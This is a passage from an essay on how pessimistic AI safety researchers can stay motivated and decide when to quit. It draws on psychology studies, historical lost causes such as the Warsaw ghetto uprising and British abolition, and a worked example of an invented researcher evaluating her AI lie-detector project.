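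Yudkowsky's worry about "trying to try" applies here, and the best defence against it is to choose a goal she can meet even if the result is bad. Learning that the detector measures length is a success if her goal is to find out whether it does, but it is a setback if her goal is to reach 95%, and then she has a motive not to look. She can also ask a colleague who doubts the method to write the test.

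### Working well while expecting the worst

Not everyone needs high expectations of success. In 1986, Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described "defensive pessimists", people who go into important tasks with lower expectations than their past results justify. They imagine in detail what could go wrong, prepare for it, and tend to do about as well as optimists with similar records.

Norem and Cantor tested whether this pessimism helped people perform. They told some students that, based on their grades, they should expect to do well on the tasks ahead. Defensive pessimists who heard this did worse than those who did not. In a later experiment, defensive pessimists threw darts more accurately after imagining what might go wrong than after relaxing.

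So a manager who reassures every gloomy colleague may be taking away something useful. Thinking through failures is also a large part of good safety research. A defensive pessimist is likely to ask early whether her detector is only measuring length, because she worries about that kind of problem.

But these students' pessimism differed from Yudkowsky's because their expectations were too low, they had usually done well before, and they believed that preparation would help. Someone convinced that every plan will fail has nothing to prepare. Defensive pessimism also seems to tire people. When Cantor and Norem followed students through college, those who used it reported more stress by their third year.

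A researcher could still be a defensive pessimist about her own experiment and a simple pessimist about humanity. The experiment is where her preparation can make a difference, and the only place where the evidence suggests gloomy expectations help.

### Joining in without expecting to win

A group might succeed at something no member could do alone. Psychologists who study collective action, such as protests and petitions, therefore ask about group efficacy, the belief that the group can achieve its aims by acting together. In *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, van Zomeren and two colleagues (2008) pooled 182 results and found that people with a stronger belief in group efficacy were moderately more likely to take part. Identification with the group and a sense of injustice were similarly linked to taking part.

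Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated the exercise with 403 samples and 123,707 people, and added moral conviction. Their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates studies of what people did, or said they had done, from studies of their intentions and attitudes:

| Motivation | Correlation with intentions and attitudes | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with the group | 0.43 | 0.30 |
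| Group efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sense of injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Group efficacy, the belief that one's group can succeed, accounts for only about 6% of the differences in what people did, and moral conviction for about 13%. It is uncertain whether moral conviction is really the stronger predictor, because only ten results linked it to behaviour, and they are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from 0.24 to 0.46.

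People who felt strongly that a cause was right also tended to think that acting together would work. In Agostini and van Zomeren's statistical model, this belief accounted for about 30% of the link between moral conviction and collective action. Most of the data come from surveys, so it is unclear which belief influences the other. Morally committed people may become hopeful about their methods, or people who think a method works may come to feel obliged to use it. Of the 216 efficacy results in the supplement's comparison, only 7 came from studies that could show cause and effect.

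Even if efficacy does cause action, organisers may not know how to increase it. Anspach and Draguljic (2025) report in *Efficacy and Action* that recent studies found no effect from the messages campaigning organisations most often use for this purpose. The optimistic climate message that Hornsey and Fielding tested also did not make people feel more able to help.

These studies mostly define success as getting what the group demands. In *Why do people engage in collective action?* (2006), Hornsey, Blackwood and colleagues suspected that protesters might have other aims. A rally can influence the public, build a movement or express what people believe, even if the government ignores it. The team asked 231 people at a rally how effective they thought it was in each of these ways and whether they intended to take part in further action.

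Members of organisations were more willing to act again if they thought the rally had helped to build an opposition movement, and no other kind of effectiveness was linked to their intentions. Non-members were more willing if they thought the rally had expressed their values and influenced the public. Neither group's intentions depended on whether they thought the rally would sway the decision makers.

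A pessimist may find this encouraging, since someone who gives an AI treaty a 3% chance can still be confident that a march will express her values or bring in new members. But *Why do people engage in collective action?* studied only people who had chosen to come to the rally, so it left out anyone who stayed home because they thought the government wouldn't listen. It also measured participants' intentions rather than what they did later.

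Later researchers have found similar motives among people who protest on behalf of others. *Acting in Solidarity* distinguishes the belief that an action will achieve its political aim (political efficacy) from the belief that it will strengthen the movement's identity. Either belief can make bystanders more willing to join. In 2013, Van Zomeren and two colleagues also distinguished believing that the group can succeed from believing that one's own contribution makes a difference. Many people who believe the group can succeed stay at home because they think it will manage without them. An optimist about AI could easily reason this way, whereas a pessimist who expects few others to take part has more reason to join.

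All of this may require people to think that change is at least possible. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* describes the hypothesis that belief in group efficacy motivates people only when hope is high, because people who think a situation can't change won't be moved by their group's strength. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren reported support for it in 2018. If they are right, this loss of motivation would affect fatalists about AI, not everyone with a high p(doom).

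Evidence about protesters applies best to campaigns. Someone who marches out of duty adds as much to the crowd as someone who expects to win, and she can go home after an afternoon. A safety researcher has to come up with good ideas for years, often alone, about something that may kill her and everyone she knows. Moral conviction may motivate her to work, but these studies didn't measure whether it helps people think well.

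## What historical lost causes show

We can't learn much from surveys of protesters about causes that take decades or are likely to kill the people who join them, but history has plenty of examples. Some people fought on knowing they would lose, and did, while others worked for something that nearly everyone thought impossible, and won. The two situations could feel much the same to the people involved.

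### The Warsaw ghetto

In November 1940 the Germans sealed about 400,000 Jews into one part of Warsaw. Marek Edelman's *The Ghetto Fights* (1945) is an account by one of the few commanders who survived the uprising there. Edelman belonged to the Bund, a Jewish socialist party.

When escaped prisoners brought news that the Germans were gassing Jews at Chełmno, most people in the Warsaw ghetto didn't believe them. Mass deportations began in July 1942, and the Bund sent Zalmen Frydrych to follow one of the trains. Railway workers told him that a full train went to Treblinka every day and came back empty, and that no food ever went there. He also met two men who had escaped from the camp. The Bund printed what he had learned, and people still refused to believe it. The Germans were giving three kilograms of bread to anyone who volunteered for deportation, and people asked why they would waste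 bread on Jews they meant to kill.

Even a tiny chance of survival discouraged resistance. In September 1942 the Germans assembled everyone who was left and handed out numbered slips to the few who could stay. Edelman thought the chance of getting one was almost nil, but people could think of nothing else. Resisting could also get others killed. Early in the occupation the Germans had shot 53 men from one apartment building because a tenant had beaten a policeman.

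By that autumn only about 60,000 people remained, and they were coming to accept that deportation meant death. The political parties formed a joint fighting force in October, after failing to agree on one in January. When the Germans came back on 18 January 1943, only five of the fifty groups fought them. Four-fifths of the organisation's members died, but the Germans broke off the deportation. In March the Germans told the 3,500 workers at a brush factory to register for "evacuation", and none did.

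German troops came to empty the ghetto for good on 19 April. Fighters armed mostly with pistols and home-made bombs drove them out on the first day, so the Germans burned the ghetto block by block. Edelman and some of the last fighters escaped through the sewers on 10 May. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, at least 7,000 Jews died fighting or in hiding. The Germans sent about 7,000 more to their deaths at Treblinka and about 42,000 to other camps, where they murdered most of them that November.

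### Honour instead of opportunity

Many sociologists explain protest by political opportunity. On this view, people may have the same grievance for years and act only when the government weakens, its leaders quarrel or a powerful ally appears, because then they have some chance of winning. Einwohner (2003), in *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943*, argued that the ghetto fighters acted because they had no opportunity. They had hardly any weapons and faced a modern army. Once they believed that the Germans would kill them whatever they did, they came to see resistance as a matter of honour, which made it possible for them to act together.

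Losing hope also removed the best argument against fighting. Someone who might survive by obeying risks her own chances and her neighbours' if she resists. If everyone is going to die anyway, she has much less to lose.

Einwohner later compared Warsaw with the ghettos of Vilna and Łódź, using about 120 video testimonies from survivors. *Hope and Honor* (Ozacky Stern, 2024), a review of the resulting book, explains that most people in Vilna opposed an armed revolt. Jacob Gens, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, had told them they would survive if they kept working. Members of the underground left to join the partisans in the forests. The historian Yehuda Bauer, quoted in Israel National News' *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, likewise said that no ghetto rebelled while its Jews still hoped to survive.

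Three ghettos are too few to settle what caused the difference, since they also differed in their leaders and in how close they were to a forest. The Warsaw fighters also still had some hope. In *Our Last Days in the Warsaw Ghetto*, a memoir published in Commentary, a survivor writes that in January 1943 hope "continued to plague us". Edelman calls that month's fighting a psychological turning point, because people saw for the first time that they could upset a German plan. The Polish underground, which had sent ten pistols in December, now sent fifty, along with fifty grenades. Surveys link protest to people's belief that they can achieve something together. That belief may have helped here too, since the fighters could expect to stop a train even if they did not expect to live.

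Edelman grew uneasy about the language of honour. In 1945 he wrote that he and his friends had been ashamed of the victims at Chełmno for not resisting. *The Banality of Heroism* (Tchorek-Bentall, 2023) contrasts this with what he told the journalist Hanna Krall in the 1970s, when he said that he and his friends had taken up arms because people have always considered shooting the highest form of heroism. He insisted that those who walked quietly to the trains had died just as honourably, and that what they did was harder than running around shooting.

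His later view shows a danger in believing that people earn dignity by fighting, because this seems to deny dignity to everyone who didn't fight. A researcher who keeps going by telling herself that she, at least, will have fought to the end may come to look down on a colleague who left to spend more time with his children.

### Governments that fell in weeks

In 1983, pollsters asked West Germans whether they expected the two Germanies to reunite in the foreseeable future. Only 7% said yes and 60% said no, according to a table from GHDI, a collection of German historical documents. The countries reunited seven years later. Havel, who didn't think hope depended on success, was in prison in Czechoslovakia until May 1989 and became its president that December.

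The economist Timur Kuran had already proposed an explanation for surprises like these in a paper he first presented in March 1988. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) discusses the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion, and the tsar fell within weeks. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini privately told his associates that the shah would survive the unrest, but the shah fled the following January.

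Kuran thinks even the leaders of a revolution can be wrong because people hide what they want. He calls this preference falsification. In his model, a person deciding which side to support in public weighs how others will treat her against the discomfort of pretending. She ignores her effect on the outcome because it is too small to matter. As the opposition grows, supporting it brings her more rewards, and she switches sides when it reaches a certain size, called her threshold. Granovetter (1978) had used thresholds to analyse riots, in which each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

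Suppose ten people live under a government most of them dislike, and each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before she will join.

| Situation | The ten thresholds | Number who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| After one person changes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| More discontented, but quiet | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

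In a group of ten, one person protests alone because each of the others is waiting until at least two people are protesting. Then the police arrest one woman's brother, and her threshold falls from two protesters to one. She joins, and two protesters are enough for someone whose threshold is still two. That person's arrival is enough for the next, and so on until all ten are protesting, even though only the woman's anger has changed.

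People in the last row are far readier to protest than people in the first. Their average threshold is 1.8, compared with 4.6, but an outsider would see only one protester in each group. Most persuasion also has no visible effect. If a campaigner lowers the highest threshold in the first group from 9 to 5, there is still one protester.

This should comfort a campaigner who has persuaded people for years without seeing any change, but it could also comfort someone whose cause is hopeless, because she can always say that her supporters are hiding. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019), which used computer simulations to test Kuran's theory, describes cascades as rare. They can also fail, because a bigger crowd offers little safety if the government is willing to shoot into it. In May 1989 as many as a million people filled the centre of Beijing. In June the army killed hundreds of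 people, perhaps thousands, and the Chinese Communist Party is still in power.

Historians also disagree about how much the protesters in eastern Europe achieved. Stephen Kotkin argues that, except in Poland, the communist establishments brought down their own system, a claim that a reviewer in The New York Review of Books considers badly overstated. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* gives much of the credit to the people who demonstrated and the people who left illegally for the West. Those who left helped to change their country, even though many of them had presumably given up on changing it.

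### Twenty years against the slave trade

The British campaign against the slave trade is a better example of persistence, because it lost repeatedly in public. Twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded a committee in London in May 1787. Thomas Clarkson toured the ports to collect evidence from sailors, and William Wilberforce argued the case in Parliament. In 1792 supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions with roughly 390,000 signatures.

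| Year | What happened in Parliament |
|---|---|
| 1791 | The Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 |
| 1792 | The Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually, but the Lords delayed the measure and it lapsed |
| 1793 | The Commons declined to take up the question again, by 61 to 53 |
| 1796 | The Commons rejected abolition by 74 to 70 |
| 1805 | The Commons rejected abolition by 77 to 70 |
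| 1807 | The Commons approved abolition by 283 to 16, and it became law |

After losing the 1796 vote, Wilberforce complained that enough of his supporters to win it had been at the opera. The campaign had larger problems by then, because Britain was at war with revolutionary France and a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had frightened many members of Parliament.

The campaigners' effort varied over twenty years. Clarkson's health broke down in 1794 and he withdrew to the Lake District, and the committee stopped meeting for several years. Both resumed work in 1804. The campaigners also changed their approach. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped design a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Ministers presented it as a war measure, and it outlawed a large part of the trade before most of its opponents had organised against it. The campaigners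 were also lucky that the new prime minister, Lord Grenville, was an abolitionist.

Each defeat was terrible for the tens of thousands of people whom British ships carried into slavery every year. But the campaigners could try again, with the petitions, evidence and parliamentary allies they had gathered.

### When people should have stopped

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders never to surrender. He kept fighting until March 1974, more than 28 years after the war ended. Search parties left newspapers and letters from his family, but he and his companions decided they were enemy tricks. They killed about 30 islanders, and two of the companions died in shoot-outs. Onoda gave up only when his former commander flew to the island and ordered him to. Crowds in Japan welcomed him home as a hero.

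Onoda was fully committed to his mission, but he wrongly treated all evidence against it as part of the enemy's plan. A safety researcher could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that everyone who criticises her project either works for an AI company or doesn't understand the danger.

The Warsaw uprising of August 1944, a year after the ghetto uprising, is a harder case. The Polish underground army rose against the Germans as Soviet troops approached. It expected to fight for a few days and fought for 63, with little Soviet help. The Germans killed between 150,000 and 200,000 civilians and destroyed most of the city. Edelman fought in this uprising too. Poles honour the fighters but still argue about whether their commanders should have ordered the attack. The Germans meant to kill everyone in the ghetto, so few people there would have survived by obeying, whereas most of the city's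 people in 1944 would probably have lived if there had been no uprising.

We can easily judge people unfairly when their hopes turn out badly. Gens's policy of working to stay alive failed in Vilna, and the Germans murdered him shortly before they liquidated the ghetto. But a similar policy kept tens of thousands of people in Łódź alive until August 1944, when the Soviet army had reached the Vistula River. If the Soviets had advanced on Łódź that summer instead of the following January, people might now remember the policy as wise.

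### The causes nobody remembers

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging only from the cases that are still visible. Suppose people take up 1,000 apparently hopeless causes and 10 succeed. Historians write about 8 of the successes and 20 of the failures, choosing those failures because the people involved were especially brave. Someone who reads all 28 stories would estimate that 29% of hopeless causes succeed, when the true figure is 1%.

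Stories of persistence leave out most failures, and the failures they include are unusually inspiring. According to the thesis *Holocaust and Heroism*, Israeli commemoration of the Holocaust gives the ghetto uprising disproportionate attention. Edelman resented this kind of selection. When Krall suggested that the uprising was valuable because it hid the memory of people who had rushed to the trains for bread, Edelman shouted that everyone thinks silent deaths mean nothing because they leave no legend.

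The record of the uprising itself has gaps of this kind. When Edelman's group escaped through the sewers, two groups of fighters stayed behind in the ghetto. The survivors outside kept in touch with them until mid-June, then lost track of them. Those fighters presumably held out longer than anyone, and nobody knows what they did or whether they thought it was worthwhile.

Success also changes how people describe the past. *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, summarizes Kuran's later work on 1989. According to the post, people who join a growing movement late tend to present themselves as long-standing members. A historian who interviews them will therefore hear about more years of quiet persistence than there were. Kuran adds that a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that it soon looks inevitable, and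 people then struggle to remember how reasonable it was to expect failure.

One remedy is to count campaigns instead of collecting stories. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan did this for 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The collection includes only campaigns that reached at least 1,000 participants, so these rates may not apply to smaller ones.

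### What carries over to AI

The ghetto fighters wanted somebody to see what they did. Edelman told Krall that they had to show it to the world outside Germany, and his 1945 account ends by asking readers to keep the memory of the dead alive. Even the Crow, in Lear's account, had descendants, but human extinction would leave no one to remember. If Scheffler is right that people care about a future they won't see, that prospect may make the work seem less worthwhile to a researcher who thinks of it as testimony.

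In Edelman's account, Sonia Nowogrodzka, a leading member of the Bund, looked out of a window in August 1942 at people returning from work and said that she belonged with the workers marching to the trains, not in the ghetto. If she went too, she said, "then, perhaps, they will not forget that they are human beings". The Germans took her two days later. What she hoped to give those people would have been worth as much if Edelman had never written it down. A researcher can offer frightened colleagues something similar, although it won't make anyone safer from AI.

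The ghetto fighters also had better evidence for their despair than anyone has for a high p(doom). They had sent Frydrych to follow the deportation train, but nobody can check a 95% estimate that way. Someone who is only 95% sure of disaster still has a great deal to lose, and if she reasons as the fighters did, she may take risks with other people's lives that only certainty could justify.

Hidden preferences could matter a lot for policy. Legislators and company employees may want AI development to slow down but hesitate to be the first to say so, and an open letter or a resignation can show them how many others agree. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman publicly agreed, as we might expect if both had been waiting for others to join them. But a race between companies is only partly like a protest. Protesters become safer as others join them, but a company may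 be more tempted to keep going as its rivals slow down, because it could then win the whole market. Public statements therefore aren't enough unless companies can also check what their rivals are doing.

For a technical problem, there may be no hidden support to reveal, and support can't make an impossible problem solvable. Mathematicians failed for centuries to prove Fermat's last theorem and to square the circle with a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle this way was impossible, while Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The long record of failure had looked much the same in both cases. Alignment could turn out to be like either problem. Researchers can learn something by testing methods on weaker AI systems, but they may get only one attempt with a system able to kill everyone.

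Wilberforce could lose in 1796 and come back. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning each year and can keep trying. Over twenty years its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Now suppose a campaign for an AI treaty has the same 10% chance each year, but there is also a 20% chance each year that a disaster ends the contest first. In the remaining 70% of cases nothing is settled and the campaign tries again. Its overall chance of winning is then

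0.10/(0.10 + 0.20) = 1/3

These figures are invented, and real campaigns don't have the same chance every year. But halving the yearly chance of disaster to 10% would raise the campaign's overall chance of winning from a third to a half, even if the campaign became no more persuasive. A pessimist who admires the abolitionists for trying again might therefore do more good by working to delay the disaster, so that other people get more attempts.

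## Putting a framing into practice, checking it and knowing when to stop

Wilberforce knew after each vote whether he had lost. A safety researcher rarely gets such a clear answer, so she has to set up her own checks on whether her plan is still worth her time. She also has to get through the months between checks, and several people who expect the worst have described how they do it.

### How four pessimists cope

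Yudkowsky wrote his December 2025 essay on staying sane because Raymond Arnold, the Solstice organiser, asked him to. He doubted it would help anyone. His first method comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and Yudkowsky decided at about age nine not to become the predictable, dramatic version of himself.

Yudkowsky also refuses to make the end of the world about himself. He once met someone who expected to build human-level AI and who, after talking to him, began agonising about having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this person had found a new way to be the centre of the story. Yudkowsky himself had spent his teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI. He says he worked out what he had done wrong, changed his policies and got on with the work.

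His last method is to decide to stay sane. He compares it to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing it and letting the picture turn into movement. He treats the picture as a plan, so he doesn't have to believe anything false about how likely he is to get up. In the same way, he never plans to fall apart when bad news comes. He thinks people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural may bring one on.

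Yudkowsky calls these methods "probably-irreproducible" and tells readers to find their own if his don't work. Arnold found it useful to be reminded that he could choose to be less melodramatic. But another reader thought the advice suited people who do stupid, dramatic things better than people with anxiety, depression or a quiet feeling that nothing matters. An AI researcher in the comments was anxious without being dramatic, and had once slept badly because of reading a book about extinction risks at bedtime. Yudkowsky agreed that how to stop feeling awful is a very different question from how to stay sane. Sotala complained that staying sane also requires knowing what to do.

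In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) compares his situation to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness, including him and his baby daughter. He refuses to feel better by believing something false or by never thinking about the danger. This leaves him with a lot of pain, and much of his guide is about living with it. He says that people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that struggling against it makes it worse. So he lets the grief stay while he eats a good meal or plays with his daughter.

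Ruby calls enjoying things now "harvesting" and preparing for the future "sowing", and thinks people need some harvesting to keep sowing. He asks whether you would burn your last $1,000 if a fire had burned the other $999,000 of your million. He also keeps working in case one of his assumptions is wrong and people get some luck they could use.

A commenter thought Ruby's determination to keep looking at doom resembled a compulsion, and suggested an exercise based on a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Ruby would spend a few minutes in private making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero. The exercise is useful even for people without a compulsion, because anyone who can't make that case has probably not considered it properly.

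Soares warns against letting your mood follow the state of the world. He imagines people having a "grim-o-meter" with about seven settings. That is far too few to register the troubles of billions of people, and anyone who tried to register them all would be stuck on the grimmest setting. He thinks grimness is for working hard on the task in front of you. When the work is done, you can go on a picnic and enjoy it without having changed your mind about the odds.

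Duncan Sabien (2023) begins *A Way To Be Okay* with advice he gives to schoolchildren: don't put your victory conditions inside someone else's head. A child who can't feel settled until her parents admit they mistreated her may wait forever. Sabien counts having done his best with what he had as a victory, one that no disaster can take away. He thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve, but says he can enjoy his life.

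To guard against guilt, Sabien adds that people often blame themselves for not taking options that never existed, such as working harder when they were at their limit. He admits that many people need the opposite advice, because they already blame everything on their circumstances.

| Account | What it asks you to do | What it may help with | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Refuse to act out a breakdown | Drama and self-absorption | Someone who is ill may blame herself for lacking a skill |
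| Ruby | Face the odds and let the feelings stay | Avoidance and false comfort | Thinking about doom may crowd out the work |
| Soares | Match your mood to the task in front of you | Constant gloom | A pleasant routine may hide a bad project |
| Sabien | Judge yourself by whether you did your best | Guilt, and dependence on results | "My best" may come to mean whatever you did |

These are four people's reports of what works for them, and people whose methods failed are less likely to publish a guide. The reports are also more useful for coping with the situation than for choosing a project, since a person can be sane, accepting, cheerful and hard-working while building something useless.

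### A plan on one page

A researcher can check her project separately from her state of mind by writing a short plan and dating it:

1. Estimate humanity's chance of survival and the marginal difference your project makes to it.
2. Estimate the marginal difference of the best other thing you could do.
3. Choose an aim for the next few months and a measure of progress.
4. Set a review date, and write down which results would change the plan.

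Ruth, an invented researcher, has spent two years building a lie detector for AI models. At the start of November she gives humanity a 10% chance of survival, so the detector can only matter in the other 90% of cases. She guesses that a working detector would prevent the disaster in one in 200 of those. She thinks she has a 20% chance of getting it to work, and that there is a 25% chance that nobody else would have built one in time. Then:

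0.90 × 0.005 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.000225

That is a little over 2 in 10,000. A government institute has offered her a job testing AI models, where she thinks her marginal difference would be 1 in 10,000. For now she stays with the detector.

All of these figures are guesses, but writing them down lets Ruth see which one she could improve. She can't do much this winter to learn how often a detector would prevent a disaster, but she can find out whether hers works. The two jobs would be equally good if her chance of getting it to work were

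0.0001/(0.90 × 0.005 × 0.25) = 0.089

So she should take the other job if that chance falls below about 9%.

She asks a colleague to train some models to lie in ways she hasn't seen, and to keep them from her until 31 March. To pass, the detector must catch at least 70% of their lies without flagging many honest answers. Ruth thinks it has an 80% chance of passing if her method is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. If it fails, her estimate that the method is sound should fall from 20% to

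(0.20 × 0.20)/(0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.059

or about 6%, and she should take the other job. If it passes, her estimate should rise to 50%, and she should stay. She writes both conclusions down in November, before she has a result to explain away.

Until then, she aims to get the detector ready for a fair test and measures her progress by the experiments she finishes. She also thinks of herself as playing to her outs. At the review she will judge this framing separately from the detector, by asking whether she worked steadily, slept and told people the truth. If the detector passes but she is miserable, she can keep the project and try another framing, take a holiday or see a doctor. Being happy would not be a reason to continue if the detector failed.

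In January, alarming news raises her p(doom) from 90% to 95%. If she changes nothing else in the calculation, the detector's marginal difference rises from 2.25 to about 2.4 in 10,000. The other job probably gains by a similar proportion, so the news gives her no reason to switch. She would have a reason if the news meant that dangerous systems will arrive in one year, because her detector needs three.

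### Signs that a framing has gone wrong

Ruth may notice that her estimates change with her mood. Ruby thinks that depression makes every prediction gloomier. He also feels tempted to raise his p(doom) because certainty is easier to bear, and because bad news may hurt less if he already expects the worst. Ruth could write down her estimate every Friday, along with her mood and any relevant news. If her chance of getting the detector to work goes from 15% to 4% after a bad week with no new results, the drop probably reflects her week rather than the detector's prospects.

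A framing can also make Ruth feel more confident than she says she is. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Ruby fears that some people who say "3%" stay motivated by relying on a much higher estimate that they never state. Ruth can check for this by noticing what surprises her. If she said in November that the detector would probably fail and is astonished when it does, she was relying on a higher estimate than the one she gave.

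Another warning sign is a plan that has come to depend on comforting but unlikely assumptions. Suppose the detector fails and Ruth says it would still work if a company gave her access to a larger model, the next generation of models lied in the same way, and she could hire two engineers. None of these conditions was in her November plan, so she has probably added them to avoid giving up the project.

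She may also start working for show, staying late where her colleagues can see her but finishing nothing. To check, she can ask herself which of this week's tasks she would still do if nobody would ever know she had done them. Or she may stop doing the work but still talk about her outs over dinner and argue about p(doom) online, even though her last experiment was in December. Her calendar is a more reliable check on this than her memory, and a colleague who reads it with her will be harder to fool than she is.

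Sometimes a framing persuades a person that the odds can't change. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay wanted to help with AI policy but found its pessimism demotivating. This reader could accept that the odds were bad, but a fixed 99% chance of doom seemed like a call to make peace with it. Someone who feels this way may do better to think about the marginal difference her work could make. If she still can't bring herself to work, she should choose a different framing, even if this one works well for her friends.

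### Why people carry on too long

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive who gives $10 million to one of two divisions of a company. Some then learned that the division they had chosen was doing badly. When they had another $20 million to divide, they gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups, whose division was doing well or had been funded by someone else, gave it between $8 million and $10 million on average.

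Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane radar can't detect. A competitor then starts selling a better one. 85% said they would spend the last million on finishing the plane. Other people read about the same inferior plane as a new suggestion, with nothing spent yet, and only 17% would put a million into it. Some of the gap may be sensible, because a nearly finished plane needs less work, though finishing it isn't worth much if nobody wants to buy it.

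These were imaginary decisions about money, while Ruth has given two years of her life to the detector. She can still adapt the second version of the question. If a stranger offered her the detector today, with its failed test, would she leave another job to work on it?

Deciding in advance when to stop seems to help people leave failing projects. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less additional money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, or if they expected others to judge them by how they made the decision instead of by how it turned out. This is an argument for managers to praise a researcher who stops a project for good reasons.

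The wording of the rule also matters. *You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022) describes experiments by Marlone Henderson and colleagues on people whose strategy was failing. Those who had planned to switch strategies as soon as they received a certain kind of bad feedback were more likely to switch than those who had only resolved to do their best, but they switched even when their results had begun to improve. Those who had planned to stop and think about whether the strategy still suited the task took the improvement into account.

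But a rule to stop and think leaves more room for excuses. Ruth could combine the two kinds of rule by deciding that, if the detector fails, she will meet her colleague within a week and leave the project unless they agree on a specific fault in the test. The colleague has to agree because Ruth could find a fault in any test if she wanted to.

It also helps that she has other work she could move to. Kappes and Schattke report that when people had only unsolvable word puzzles to work on, most kept trying until their time ran out. When they could switch to something else, optimists left the puzzles sooner than the others. So hopeful people don't always persist longest, and a researcher who never looks at other jobs makes it harder for herself to leave a bad one.

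Some people find it a relief to rule out stopping altogether. The Effective Altruism Forum post *uncertainty about my impact used to cause tons of anxiety* describes how its writer kept comparing a life of hard work and sacrifice with an easier one spent having fun, then realised they would keep trying even with basically no hope. The writer compared the relief to burning the ships after landing. But people who rule out stopping can't respond to evidence that they should stop. Ruth can get much of the same relief by refusing to reconsider until 31 March, unless something happens that makes the test pointless.

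### What happens to people who let go

Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues study how people respond when they can't reach a goal. As *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* explains, they measure two separate tendencies. Goal disengagement is withdrawing commitment and effort from an unattainable goal, and goal re-engagement is finding and pursuing other goals. A person may be good at one and bad at the other.

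A 2020 meta-analysis of 31 samples found that both tendencies were weakly correlated with a better quality of life (0.08 for disengagement and 0.19 for re-engagement). Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) pooled 235 studies in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* and added flexibility, a general willingness to adjust one's goals to circumstances.

| Tendency | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with distress, such as anxiety and depression | Correlation with progress on goals |
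|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No clear link | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Re-engagement | 0.26 | −0.21 | No clear link |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

People who let go of goals more easily are somewhat less distressed, but no happier. Those who take up new goals tend to be happier and less distressed, and to report more purpose in life. *Letting go or giving up?* cites earlier research in which people who gave up goals without finding new ones reported feeling lonely and empty. So if Ruth stops working on her detector, she should probably put more effort into choosing what comes next than into getting over it.

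Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, and there are signs that journals published favourable results more often. It's also unclear which causes which, since depression could make it harder to take up new goals. Letting go of goals doesn't suit everyone either. In *Goal adjustment and well-being after an acquired brain injury*, people who gave up goals more easily were less satisfied with their lives, although those who took up new ones were more satisfied.

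These studies also concern goals that people can't reach, and preventing an AI catastrophe may be reachable. The findings give Ruth a reason not to fear that stopping would ruin her life, but she can't use them to decide whether humanity's need for her outweighs her own need for rest.

Ruby suggests that depression may be useful when someone is stuck, because the brain withdraws motivation from a path that isn't working. Some psychologists have proposed something similar, but Riddell and colleagues found no clear evidence that bad moods lead people to disengage. They found that disengagement was more strongly linked to negative feedback about whether a goal was suitable, and to an "action crisis", in which a person who has met repeated setbacks keeps wondering whether to carry on. If Ruth has felt low for weeks, she should treat that first as a health problem, and only as weak evidence about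 her detector.

### Leaving a plan, a job or the cause

Someone who says "I'm thinking of quitting" may want to change her plan, her job or her cause, and each change needs a different reason. Riddell and colleagues distinguish similar ways to re-engage. A person can find other means to the same larger goal, choose a new larger goal, or scale the old one down.

If Ruth gave up the detector to test models for the government, she would be leaving a plan. She could do this without feeling less committed, as long as she believed the new plan would help more. MIRI's leaders made the same kind of change when they turned from research to policy. Someone who finds such a change hard may have confused their method with their purpose.

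A person may have good reason to leave a job even when her plan is sound. Her employer may be making the danger worse, or the hours may be making her ill. Ladish, for instance, left Anthropic but has kept working to reduce the risk. Anyone thinking of leaving should compare the difference they make inside the organisation, given who would replace them, with what they could do outside it.

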